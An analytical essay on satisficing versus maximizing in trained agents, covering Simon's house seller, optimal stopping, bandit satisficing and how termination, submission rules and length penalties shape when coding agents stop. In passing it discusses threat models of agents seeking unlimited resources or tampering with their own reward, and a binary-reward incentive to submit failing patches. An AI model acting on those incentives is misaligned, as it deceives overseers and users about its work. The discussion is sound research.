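# Why stopping at the first acceptable solution need not show that a trained agent is satisficing

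## Satisficing, maximizing and what an early stop is taken to show

To satisfice is to take the first option found that is good enough, without looking for the best one. Economists have used the word since the 1950s to describe how people and firms decide. Writers on artificial intelligence now also apply it to agents, which are programs, mostly built around a large language model, that carry out a task over many steps. A satisficer is usually contrasted with a maximizer, which chooses whatever it expects to yield the most of some quantity. It seems easy to tell the two apart by when an agent stops working.

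Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an open-source library. The agent edits a file, runs the project's tests, sees them pass and says it is finished. Its patch duplicates twenty lines that a helper function in the next file already provides. The agent could have written a cleaner patch, and it still had most of its budget of steps, time and money.

Maintainers would often reject AI-written patches that pass an automated grader. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines patches written for SWE-bench Verified, an automatically graded benchmark of real software issues. For this study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the grader, even after an adjustment for noise in their verdicts (they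 accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged). Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, and METR thinks better prompting would likely fix many of those. That suggests the agents could have written better code than they submitted. But the newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the maintainers saw only finished patches, so nobody observed what an agent would have done with more steps.

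The inference examined here is that an agent that stops at a good enough solution does not maximize. This is a claim about what the agent wants, so it goes further than the common remark that agents have limited means. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes that remark when it describes real agents, human and artificial, as satisficers because their information, computing power and time are finite. It counts the decision to terminate among the ways they ration those resources. An agent with limited resources could still want as much as it can get.

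If stopping early did show that an agent is satisficing, that would matter to the dispute over whether trained networks pursue goals without limit. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* grants that maximizing a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes, seems to give an agent a reason to control nearly everything, but it notes an exception for functions that are easy to satiate. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this exception offers little hope. It says that one insatiable goal among many satiable ones makes the whole set insatiable, and that even an agent that only wanted a certain car to be red could use resources forever to become more certain that it was. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its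 own feedback* similarly claims that an agent able to interfere with its own reward would always find some further risk to it worth removing. An agent that writes an adequate patch and halts looks like a counterexample to these arguments, but whether it is one depends on what else could have made it halt.

### Simon's house seller

The classic account of satisficing comes from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economic theory assumed a chooser who knows the options, can rank all their outcomes and picks the best. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or can, choose this way when the choice is at all complex. His model assumes much less about the chooser. A payoff function V sorts outcomes into satisfactory (V = 1) and unsatisfactory (V = 0), and the boundary between them is the aspiration level. The chooser examines options one after another and takes the first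 it finds satisfactory.

Simon's example is a person selling a house, who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Simon himself raised the obvious objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, though both are satisfactory. One of his replies is that the seller may never face that choice, because offers tend to arrive in sequence and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. The alternative to accepting $16,000 is then an unknown later offer, which may be lower.

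The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, which in the long run helps to ensure that some option will pass. A chooser can also respond to failure by considering more options without changing the level, and Simon called an organism more persistent the more it relies on this. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, interpret the upward adjustment more loosely than Simon described it. In their version of the house sale, the seller also raises the threshold after a run of offers just below it.

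A learning rule can have such a level built into it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies one called Risk-sensitive Satisficing, for an agent that chooses repeatedly among a few actions with uncertain payoffs. The rule values an action i at

(nᵢ / N) × (Eᵢ − S),

where nᵢ / N is the share of past trials that went to the action, Eᵢ is its estimated payoff and S is the aspiration level. While every action falls short of S, all the values are negative, and the actions tried most often tend to have the lowest. An agent that picks the highest value therefore drifts toward actions it has neglected. Once some action exceeds S, each further trial of it raises its value and the agent settles. If S is set too high for any action to reach, exploration never settles. For an agent built on this rule "it satisfices" is a plain description of the mechanism, since one can point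 to S in the formula and change it.

The mechanism is harder to identify from outside, as the house sale shows. Simon postponed the question of how a seller might set the acceptance price rationally in his 1953 draft of the paper, written for the RAND Corporation, and answered it in an appendix to the published version. If the seller knows the probability distribution of offers on each day, they maximize the expected sale price by setting each day's acceptance price equal to the amount they can expect to get by refusing that day and choosing optimally from the next day on. The seller can compute these prices by working backward from the last day.

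Suppose a seller who wants the highest expected price must sell within three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $17,000 (the figures are only an illustration). On the third day the seller has to take whatever comes, which is worth $14,000 on average, so $14,000 is the lowest offer worth accepting on the second day. The seller would therefore turn down $10,000 on the second day and wait, which makes reaching that day worth the average of $14,000, $15,000 and $17,000, or about $15,333. That is the lowest offer worth accepting on the first day, so the seller refuses $15,000 on the first day and accepts it on the second. A satisficer whose aspirations sink after a disappointing day would do the same, so someone watching the sale could not tell which kind of seller it was.

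The sellers differ in what they know and compute. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon allowed that, in long-run equilibrium, choice with adjustable aspiration levels might be equivalent to optimal choice once the costs of search are counted. He favored satisficing because a person could actually do it, with very incomplete information and a reasonable amount of calculation.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

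In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives numerical scores for what it does, and changes in ways that tend to bring higher scores. Much of the training that turns a language model into a coding agent is reinforcement learning.

The reward is the agent's score. In the coding case, the simplest reward is binary, with 1 for a patch that meets the success condition (here, passing the tests) and 0 otherwise. A graded reward would rise with the quality of the patch. The policy is the trained rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action. For a modern agent, the policy is a neural network, and its actions include opening a file, editing a line and running the tests. Submitting the work as finished is also an action, so training can make it more or less likely, like any other.

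An episode is one attempt at a task, from its start to the point after which the agent can earn no more reward. Termination is the end of the episode. It can happen because the environment ends the episode, as when a game is over, because the agent submits, or because the episode reaches a limit on time or steps.

There remains the question of how to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual device is a discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, their total value at the start, the return, is

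G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.90 to the return, and one that arrives after a hundred steps adds about 0.37. With γ = 1, the reward adds 1 no matter when it arrives.

The coding agent stopped at the first solution that met the success condition, although better ones may have existed. "First-acceptable stopping" is a convenient name for this behavior because it leaves the reason open. "Satisficing" implies that the agent stopped because it had reached its aspiration level and wanted nothing more.

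Simon's own paper describes a case where stopping at the first acceptable option clearly has an explanation other than satisficing. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without worrying about whether another move also forces mate. Few people would take this as a sign of modest ambitions, since a win is the highest result the game offers and a more elegant win counts for no more. The coding agent is in the same position under binary reward. A patch that passes the tests already earns the maximum reward of 1, so an agent that maximizes reward has nothing to gain by polishing it.

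### Three claims in the words "it maximizes"

The conclusion "it does not maximize" is also ambiguous. People who say that a trained agent maximizes reward may be describing how it was trained, how well it scores or what it is trying to achieve.

As a claim about training, the sentence is close to a definition. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, describes the field as learning to act so as to maximize a numerical reward signal. Policy-gradient methods, which are widely used on language models, adjust the network so that actions that led to high reward become more probable in similar situations. This is a fact about the algorithm that one can confirm by reading the training code, and it holds even for agents that end up scoring badly.

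Reward-optimality is a property of the finished behavior. A policy is reward-optimal in an environment if no other policy has a higher expected return there. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms reach such a policy, but only under conditions that large-scale training does not meet. *General agents contain world models* (2025) observes that real agents are rarely optimal, especially on long tasks with many subgoals, and uses the weaker notion of a bounded agent, whose failure rate stays within a fixed margin of the optimal agent's on goals up to a certain complexity. The definition assumes that the agent is competent, but not that it is rational in the sense of decision theory. One can thus call a policy optimal, or nearly so, without any view of what goes on inside it, and even a lookup table could qualify.

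The fear of limitless goals depends on the claim that the agent itself represents some quantity and pursues it. That claim is incomplete unless it specifies the quantity, which could be the reward, the number of passing tests, the user's approval or something nobody had in mind. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues against inferring that an agent pursues reward from the fact that it was trained with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects exactly as strongly as it selects for reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced animals that mostly want other things. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward, which is a much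 stronger condition than scoring well. Researchers still dispute how often training produces such agents, but his distinction does not depend on the answer.

The coding agent's stop bears most directly on the claim about behavior, but it is weak evidence even for that unless we know the reward scheme. If training gave extra reward for clean code, and that reward was worth the additional steps, then stopping with duplicated lines still in the code would show that the policy was not reward-optimal. If training rewarded only passing tests, the same stop is consistent with a perfect score. The stop is not evidence either way about the training procedure.

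The stop is even less direct evidence of what the agent is pursuing. One agent might submit because a working patch is all it wants. Another might want as much reward as possible and submit because no more is available in this episode. A third might have no real goal, only a learned habit of submitting when the tests pass. All three submit the same patch at the same step. In a later reassessment of his essay, Turner concedes that different motivations can produce identical behavior and that researchers have no reliable method for testing why an AI took a given action. To tell the three agents apart, an observer needs a setting in which they would act differently, and the first step is to check what reward the cleaner patch would have earned.

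## Why a reward maximizer stops at the first success

Under binary reward, the cleaner patch would have earned no more than the clumsy one. A reward maximizer usually also has a reason not to write the cleaner one, because extra work takes time and can break working code.

The argument is easiest to make exact for an agent that knows it holds an acceptable solution, such as a coding agent that can run the very tests that decide its reward. (An agent that cannot check its own success faces a different problem.)

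### One more step after success

Suppose the agent can submit now or take one more step and then submit. Submitting now yields 1. If it takes the step, the reward arrives later, so the agent has to multiply it by the discount factor γ. The step may also spoil the solution, which happens with probability ε and leaves a reward of 0. Finally, the step may have a cost c, such as a small penalty that the training setup charges for every action. The expected return from one more step is then

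γ(1 − ε) − c.

Since γ and 1 − ε are at most 1 and c is not negative, this cannot exceed 1. It is less than 1 if γ is less than 1, or if ε or c is greater than 0. Any one of these conditions makes a maximizer strictly prefer to stop.

The preference for stopping can be slight. If γ = 0.99, each extra step has a 2% risk of spoiling the solution and no other penalty, and stopping now is worth 1, then stopping after one more step is worth about 0.97 and stopping after ten more is worth about 0.74. An agent that is only roughly optimal might well take an extra step or two.

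A better plan for the extra steps would not help, because no plan can end in a reward above 1. But the risk ε depends on what the agent can undo. A coding agent that saves a copy of the working version can always go back to it, so ε is effectively zero and the only reasons to stop are delay and cost.

If γ = 1 and both ε and c are 0, an agent with an acceptable solution earns exactly 1 whether it submits at once or takes fifty more steps first, provided that it submits before its budget runs out. Stopping at the first success is therefore reward-optimal, but it is not the only reward-optimal policy. For example, the agent could spend forty steps removing duplicated lines, or renaming variables to no purpose, and still earn 1.

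When stopping and continuing a search are worth exactly the same, mathematicians settle the tie by convention. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on the theory of when to stop a search, says that either choice is fine in this case and has the searcher stop. Training has no such convention. If early and late submission earn the same reward, the learning algorithm has no reward difference to push the network toward submitting sooner, so the network may keep whatever habit it already had.

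A maximizer of binary reward must stop at its first success only if delay, risk or resource use makes further work worse than stopping. Otherwise, stopping and continuing earn the same reward, and a maximizer might do either. Since a maximizer might stop early in both cases, an early stop doesn't show that an agent is a satisficer. And when the rewards are tied, an agent that keeps polishing its solution has not shown that it wants quality.

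### Three agents that stop at 0.7

In a simple example, each attempt at a task produces a solution whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of earlier attempts. A solution passes if its quality is at least 0.7, so each attempt has a 30% chance of passing. The agent sees the quality of every attempt.

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.7 stops at the first attempt that scores at least 0.7. A maximizer of binary reward also stops at its first success if each attempt carries a small penalty c. If each attempt passes with probability 0.3, trying until one passes takes 1/0.3 attempts on average. At γ = 1, the expected return is therefore 1 − c/0.3, which is better than the zero return from stopping without a success whenever c is below 0.3. Once an attempt has passed, another would add a penalty but no reward.

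Both agents make about 3.3 attempts on average, and the quality they submit is spread evenly between 0.7 and 1, with a mean of 0.85. For any sequence of attempts, they also submit the same one. If the attempts score 0.42, 0.55 and 0.78, for example, both agents submit the third.

One might expect an agent that cares about quality to behave differently. Consider a third agent, which maximizes the quality of what it submits minus a cost c for each attempt. This agent always prefers a better solution to a worse one. If its best solution so far has quality r, another attempt helps only if it lands above r. Counting the attempts that do not help as zero, the average improvement is

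∫ᵣ¹ (x − r) dx = (1 − r)²/2.

Another attempt is worthwhile as long as this exceeds c. The agent's threshold is the quality at which the two are equal:

c = (1 − r)²/2, or r = 1 − √(2c).

With c = 0.045, the threshold is 1 − √0.09 = 0.7. The third agent therefore also stops at the first attempt that reaches 0.7, after 3.3 attempts on average and at a mean quality of 0.85. The attempts reduce its payoff by about 0.15 on average, which leaves an expected net payoff of 0.70. This always equals the threshold in this kind of search, because the agent should reject any solution worth less than starting again.

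*Applications. Markov Models* gives the general version. If each offer X comes independently from the same known distribution, the threshold V solves E(X − V)⁺ = c, where (X − V)⁺ is the amount by which an offer exceeds V, or zero if it does not. The same rule is optimal whether or not the searcher can return to earlier offers. An agent that keeps all its old drafts would never go back to one, because every old draft was below the threshold and the threshold stays the same.

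The third agent matches the other two only at this particular cost:

| Cost per attempt | Threshold of the quality maximizer | Average number of attempts | Mean quality submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.045 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |

The satisficer and the maximizer of binary reward would stop at 0.7 in every row, so their agreement is much more robust than the third agent's, which depends on a coincidence between the cost and the pass mark. But an observer who does not know the agent's cost per attempt cannot rule out that coincidence. Delay can produce it too, since a discount factor of about 0.94 per attempt gives a quality maximizer a threshold of 0.7 even with no cost.

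### Optimal search and aspiration levels

Economists have long known that costly search can look like satisficing. In his Nobel lecture, Simon recalls that George Stigler's 1961 analysis of shopping for a used car brought search back under utility maximization by equating the cost of searching with its marginal return. The same condition fixed r above. Radner's 1970s lecture *Satisficing* uses costly search with a known distribution of offers as its example of an optimal policy that takes the form of an aspiration level.

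An agent may have a stopping point even when the quantity it wants has no upper limit. *Applications. Markov Models* includes a problem about a burglar who adds to his haul with each burglary and loses everything if he is caught. Let β be the chance of getting away with a burglary and m the average take. If he has a haul of s and attempts one more burglary, he will have β(s + m) on average, so he should retire once s reaches βm/(1 − β). If he escapes nine times out of ten, he should retire when his haul equals the take from nine average burglaries. Beyond that point he still wants more money, but another burglary would lower his expected haul. The coding agent likewise has a reason to stop when further work could spoil its solution.

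Radner warns against generalizing from such cases. He notes that some fairly simple search problems have optimal policies that no aspiration level can describe, even one that changes with past observations. This can happen when an offer also gives information about what else is available.

For example, suppose tasks come in two kinds, which the agent cannot tell apart in advance. On the hard kind, every attempt has quality 0.5. On the easy kind, each attempt has quality 0.6 or 1.0 with equal chance. The agent maximizes the quality of the solution it accepts minus a penalty of 0.1 per attempt. If the first attempt has quality 0.5, the task must be hard and another attempt can't improve the result, so the agent stops. If the first attempt has quality 0.6, the task must be easy and another attempt has an even chance of adding 0.4. The expected gain of 0.2 exceeds the penalty of 0.1, so the agent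 continues. It therefore accepts 0.5 but rejects 0.6, which no satisficer with a single threshold would do.

Optimal search thus resembles satisficing only in particular environments. Radner thought that theorists of bounded rationality should start from the observation that people use aspiration levels even in complicated problems, and study what follows from that, rather than go on cataloguing optimal policies for ever more complicated searches.

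### Satisficing rewritten as maximizing

A satisficer and a maximizer of binary reward behave alike because Simon's two-valued payoff function is a binary reward, with the aspiration level as the success condition. Simon observed that once someone with this payoff has found a satisfactory alternative, they can be certain that further information would not improve their choice. This is the stop-or-continue argument without the discount factor, cost or risk.

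In his 1953 draft, Simon used a payoff with three values, in which a price of $15,000 for the house was acceptable and anything above it was very satisfactory. Someone who maximizes that payoff has a reason to hold out for more than an acceptable price. They would have no such reason if the payoff had only two values, one for acceptable prices and one for unacceptable ones.

Simon also compared satisficing with a distinction from linear programming, a method for planning under constraints. A planner can look for the best plan, or can require only that the payoff exceed some amount. That requirement becomes another constraint, and any plan that satisfies all the constraints will do. A grader's pass mark likewise turns the quality of a patch into a constraint.

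In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) applied the idea to learning. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, without knowing their average payoffs. The usual aim is to collect as much as possible. Reverdy and colleagues instead called the learner satisfied if the average payoff of the chosen arm reaches a threshold. They also set a tolerance δ for the learner's uncertainty about whether the arm meets that threshold. They argued that each version of the satisficing problem is equivalent to a standard bandit problem with a maximizing objective.

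If only the best arm can meet the threshold and the learner tolerates no doubt, satisficing is the ordinary bandit problem, since the learner must find the best arm to be satisfied. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* makes the same observation about its own aspiration level. In the analysis by Reverdy and colleagues, whether the learner ever stops exploring depends on its tolerance for doubt, δ, and not on the height of the threshold. With δ = 0 it never stops, because no finite number of trials gives certainty. With any positive δ it settles after a finite time, even if it is looking for the best arm, so settling may only show that it tolerates some doubt.

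Reverdy and colleagues also considered a threshold on each single payoff. A payoff then counts as 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, so only an arm's probability of success matters. If the payoffs follow a normal distribution, the arm with the highest success probability is the one whose mean lies the most standard deviations above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70. An arm with mean 80 and standard deviation 10 succeeds about 84% of the time, and an arm with mean 90 and standard deviation 40 only about 69% of the time. Someone who maximizes successes chooses the first arm, and someone who maximizes the payoff itself chooses the second. Satisficing on the payoff is therefore equivalent to maximizing successes, so anyone who says that an agent maximizes has to specify which quantity.

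One of the equivalences was wrong in a way that matters for learning. Reverdy and colleagues treated the case where several arms are good enough and the learner requires certainty as a problem of identifying all of those arms. They concluded that the learner's total shortfall below the threshold must keep growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023) pointed out that a satisficer needs only one good arm.

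Their simplest algorithm tries every arm once. After that it plays the arm with the best average so far if that average reaches the threshold, and a random arm otherwise. If at least one arm's true average exceeds the threshold, the total expected shortfall stays below a constant, however long the learner plays. Standard maximizing algorithms such as UCB1 do not achieve this, because they keep returning to inferior arms to check that they have not missed the best one. The constant bound relies on payoffs that never change. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that existing results mostly make this assumption, and studies learners whose payoffs shift from time to time.

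The correction doesn't change the main point. A satisficing learner that minimizes its total shortfall below a threshold S is still maximizing something, namely the sum of the arms' mean payoffs with each mean capped at S. This capped sum is easier to maximize than the uncapped one, and a learner built for it explores less.

### What is left of the distinction

The distinction between satisficing and maximizing is real, even though one can redescribe a satisficer as a maximizer of a capped or two-valued quantity. The three agents in the running example all stop at 0.7, but for different reasons, so they would respond differently to changes. The satisficer's 0.7 is its own aspiration level. The binary-reward maximizer uses the grader's pass mark, and the quality maximizer's threshold follows from the penalty for each attempt and the spread of qualities. If the pass mark rose to 0.8 and all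 three knew it, only the binary-reward maximizer would hold out for 0.8. If the penalty for each attempt fell, only the quality maximizer would become choosier.

A single change can distinguish all three agents. Suppose that no attempt can now exceed 0.6, that qualities are spread evenly below that, that each attempt still carries a penalty of 0.045, and that the agents know all this. The binary-reward maximizer gives up at once, since it would incur the penalty with no chance of passing. The quality maximizer lowers its threshold to about 0.37 and accepts the first solution that reaches it. A satisficer whose aspiration level stays fixed at 0.7 keeps searching until its budget runs out. But a satisficer of Simon's kind would lower its aspiration level after repeated failure, and might then be hard to tell from the quality maximizer again.

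The agents also differ in what they must know and compute. The quality maximizer needs to know the penalty for each attempt and the distribution of qualities, while the satisficer needs only a quality threshold. Simon thought that real house sellers start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in, without calculating probabilities. In his Nobel lecture, he described theories of this kind as about how to decide rather than what to decide.

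However, a satisficing process need not produce modest results. In a model that Radner analyzed, a manager starts looking for improvements only when performance has fallen by a fixed amount, and stops once it has returned to the level at which the last search ended. Each search ends at or above that level, so the target never falls and sometimes rises. Under favorable conditions, performance grows without limit, even though the manager only ever tries to return to the previous level.

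An optimizing process can also produce a simple one. Simon allowed that an organism may have a hierarchy of rational mechanisms, in which one mechanism rationally adjusts the aspiration level. In a trained network, the learning algorithm could make this adjustment. Over many episodes, it could shift the quality at which the network submits a solution until no further shift raises the reward. The resulting network would only compare each solution with a fixed standard. Such an agent would satisfice internally, but its policy would still be reward-optimal in its training environment.

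## How training setups end an episode, and what each teaches about stopping

Training can adjust when an agent stops only if the agent chooses when to stop, and in many environments it doesn't. In chess, for example, the rules end the game at checkmate. Some episodes run for a fixed time whatever the agent achieves, while others last until the agent submits its work. Agents trained in these different ways have very different experience of what happens after they succeed.

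### When success ends the episode

Most games and many control tasks end as soon as the agent succeeds or fails. Temporal-difference learning, a common training method, shows what an agent can learn from such an ending. The method keeps an estimate V(s), the value of state s, of the return that the agent can expect from that state on. After each step it moves the estimate for the current state toward a target,

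r + γ(1 − d)V(s′),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and d is 1 if the episode terminated on this step and 0 otherwise. On an ordinary step the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. At termination the second term vanishes and only r is left.

Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing for anything else, and the episode ends at the exit. The training target for the last step is 1, regardless of the value the network would assign to the exit. The agent never acts from the exit, so it is never trained on what to do there. If someone later puts it in a maze where the episode continues after the exit, the network will still produce an action. Whether the agent stands still or walks back into the maze would depend on how the network generalizes from positions before the exit, so standing still would not be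 evidence that the agent is satisficing.

Setting the value after termination to zero is correct if no reward could have followed, as in a finished game. But the effect on behavior depends on how zero compares with the value of continuing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an agent that would receive it loses 100 by ending the episode. If the reward is −1 per step, continuing is worth −100, and the agent gains 100 by ending the episode.

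*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison with two test tasks, adapted from an example in a 2018 paper by Kostrikov and colleagues. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode at once.

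The tasks are meant for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or comparisons of behavior, without seeing the reward. Such an algorithm may infer a reward that is positive everywhere, or negative everywhere, merely because of its implementation. If it also values terminal states at zero, the sign of the inferred reward determines whether the agent prolongs the episode or ends it.

Freire and colleagues found this in three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning, an algorithm that rewards an agent for behavior that a second network cannot distinguish from a demonstrator's. Two of the implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than a random policy on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. All three were trained on an optimal expert's demonstrations, but whether their agents ended the episode depended on the code, not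 the task. Such an implementation would look better than it is on a benchmark where the right behavior happens to match its bias.

In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) analyzed the same problem for hand-written rewards. People who train robots often end an episode early for safety or to save time. Further rewards could have followed, so assigning the final state a value of zero is only a guess. If the rewards are always positive, the guess is too low and the agent avoids endings, including successful ones. Rewards that are always negative make the guess too high, so the agent seeks endings out, including failures.

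To test this, Kobayashi added a constant to the rewards of several simulated tasks so that they were always positive or always negative. In a task that never ended, this shift would not change which policy is best. But when the task was to balance a double pendulum, agents trained with the usual value of zero after termination averaged about 5,500 points with positive rewards and 36 with negative ones. With negative rewards, an agent could limit its total penalty by letting the pendulum fall, which ended the episode. Under a second learning algorithm, the average dropped from about 8,700 to 36. Kobayashi then used a deliberately low estimate of the value after termination, which raised the scores with negative rewards to about 6,000 and 8,100.

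The same effect can keep an agent from finishing a task it could easily finish. Suppose it gets a reward of 0.1 for each step close to a goal and 1 for touching the goal, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, staying close forever yields a return of 0.1/0.01 = 10, so a reward maximizer hovers next to the goal without touching it. If the reward for each step close to the goal is −0.1 instead, a reward maximizer touches the goal immediately. An observer might call the first agent insatiable and the second easily satisfied, although both maximize their return.

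### When the episode continues after success

Some environments keep running after the agent succeeds. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains a collection of simulated robot tasks called Gymnasium-Robotics, the task FetchReach continues indefinitely, so an episode ends only when the software cuts it off, by default after 50 steps. The foundation's *Push* page describes a related task in which a robot arm has to push a block to a target on a table and keep it there.

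The usual reward in these tasks is −1 for each step the block is away from the target and 0 for each step it is there. If the block arrives after 12 steps and stays, the return over 50 steps is about −12 (at γ = 1). If it later slides off for 10 steps, the return is about −22. The agent therefore learns to move the block quickly and then hold it in place.

An arm resting beside a block that is on its target is still avoiding a loss at every step, though it might look as if it has what it wanted and has stopped. If someone nudged the block away, a well-trained agent would push it back. Unlike the agent in the maze, this one has learned what to do after it succeeds.

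The people running the training set the 50-step limit for convenience, and it is not part of the task. A learning algorithm that accounts for this keeps d = 0 when the software cuts the episode off, so γV(s′) stays in the target and the agent learns to act as if the task continued. If a programmer sets d = 1 there, the target again counts the future as worth zero, which brings back the same biases. Kobayashi notes that newer benchmark software has begun to distinguish time limits from other endings.

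An episode that continues after success can also teach an agent to leave the goal. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. One optional setting makes the environment pick a new goal as soon as the robot arrives, so the agent has a reason to set off again immediately. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for a 2023 version describe a bug in this setting. The environment moved the goal before it calculated the reward, so the reward was always zero, even on arrival, and an agent trained under the bug had no reason to reach the goal.

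### When the agent submits its work

Coding agents usually have to decide when they are finished. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to fix software issues using a small set of commands. One command, "submit", takes no arguments and ends the episode. The model receives a binary reward at the end, based on the test result, and no reward for earlier steps.

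An agent with a submit command may also fail to use it. In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), only a successfully submitted patch can earn a reward. Every other episode earns 0, even if the code in the repository is correct. The agent has 300 seconds to interact with the environment. Attempts averaged between 228 and 277 seconds, depending on the model and the sandbox, and a single hanging command can use up 60 seconds before it times out.

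An agent with a passing patch and little time left therefore risks a lot by continuing. In the earlier comparison between submitting now and taking one more step, ε was the chance that the extra step would spoil the solution. A time limit raises ε even if the agent never touches its patch again, because the agent may run out of time before submitting, and an unsubmitted patch is worth nothing.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Master* that, early in reinforcement learning, their agent sometimes kept writing and revising its own tests without submitting anything. About 20% of attempts ran out of steps, time or tokens and earned 0. When the researchers graded the code left by these truncated attempts, they found that about 24.3% had already solved the issue, so roughly one attempt in twenty contained a correct solution but earned nothing. The average reward fell, and training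 eventually collapsed.

The researchers attributed the missing submissions to the agent's underconfidence and to tests it wrote that were stricter than the task required. They changed the rule so that when the budget runs out, the software submits whatever the repository contains. The attempt then earns α times the normal reward, with α = 0.5, so a passing patch earns 0.5 instead of the 1 it would earn if the agent had submitted it.

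Under the new rule, an agent with a passing patch thus earns 0.5 more by stopping voluntarily than by running out of budget, compared with 1 more under Yuan and colleagues' rule. A failing patch always earns 0, so if a patch passes with probability p, submitting it gives an expected reward p/2 higher than letting the budget run out under the new rule. Suppose that working up to the limit would raise the probability to q but leave no time to submit. Continuing would give a higher expected reward only if q/2 were greater than p, so the extra work would have to more than double the chance of passing.

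However, the bonus depends on whether the agent submits the patch itself, not on when. Song and colleagues allow up to 150 turns, and a passing patch earns 1 whether the agent submits it at turn 40 or turn 140. The agent therefore has a reason to submit before the limit, but it earns nothing extra by submitting as soon as it has a passing patch.

### Rewards that fall with length

Golubev and colleagues made longer attempts earn less. Once an attempt reaches a threshold of L steps, they subtract a penalty of

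(n − L)/(T − L),

where n is the number of steps taken and T is the maximum. The penalty rises in a straight line from 0 at the threshold to 1 at the maximum. If the threshold were 100 steps and the maximum 150, each step past 100 would cost 0.02.

The following table compares what a passing patch would earn under the three rules if each allowed 150 steps (the real limits differ, and the threshold of 100 is only an illustration):

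| What happens to the passing patch | No submission, no reward | Forced submission at half reward | Penalty after step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent submits at step 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent submits at step 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent submits at step 125 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent has not submitted at step 150 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 or less |

Under all three rules, stopping and continuing earn the same reward for the first 100 steps, apart from any risk that continuing spoils the patch or uses up some other budget. After that, only the penalty makes an earlier submission worth more, so it corresponds to c, the reward lost by taking an extra step.

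The penalty also applies to failing attempts, so an agent that is stuck past the threshold does better to submit a bad patch now than later. Golubev and colleagues observe that even a plain binary reward encourages an agent to submit "at any cost", since a wrong patch earns at least as much as no patch. An agent can therefore submit early without having found an acceptable solution.

Context limits work much like step limits. A language model can take in only so many tokens at once, and each command and its output count toward that limit. Golubev and colleagues trained first with a limit of about 65,000 tokens and then with 131,000, and doubled the maximum number of turns at the same time. In the second stage, the agent took considerably more steps per attempt, and more of its attempts ended in a submission. It could work for longer and still finish, although they had also made the training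 problems harder.

Some researchers penalize every token instead. *Think Dense, Not Long* studies a reward of 1 minus a small constant times the length for a correct response, and 0 for an incorrect one. The penalty applies from the first token, so a reward maximizer with a correct answer should stop immediately. Whether the trained model does so also depends on how the training algorithm converts rewards into changes to the network.

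### Pressure from the update rule

Reward affects the network only through an update rule, which can favor shorter or longer attempts even when they earn the same reward. Song and colleagues used a modified version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples a group of attempts for each task. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The standard version of GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of four attempts pass, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the passing attempts have an advantage of +1 and the failing ones −1. The algorithm then raises the probability of an attempt's tokens if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

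Under GRPO with a binary reward, if every attempt in a group passes, every advantage is 0. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) points out that such a group gives the algorithm no contrast to learn from. On a task that the agent always solves, this reward therefore does not train the agent to submit either sooner or later.

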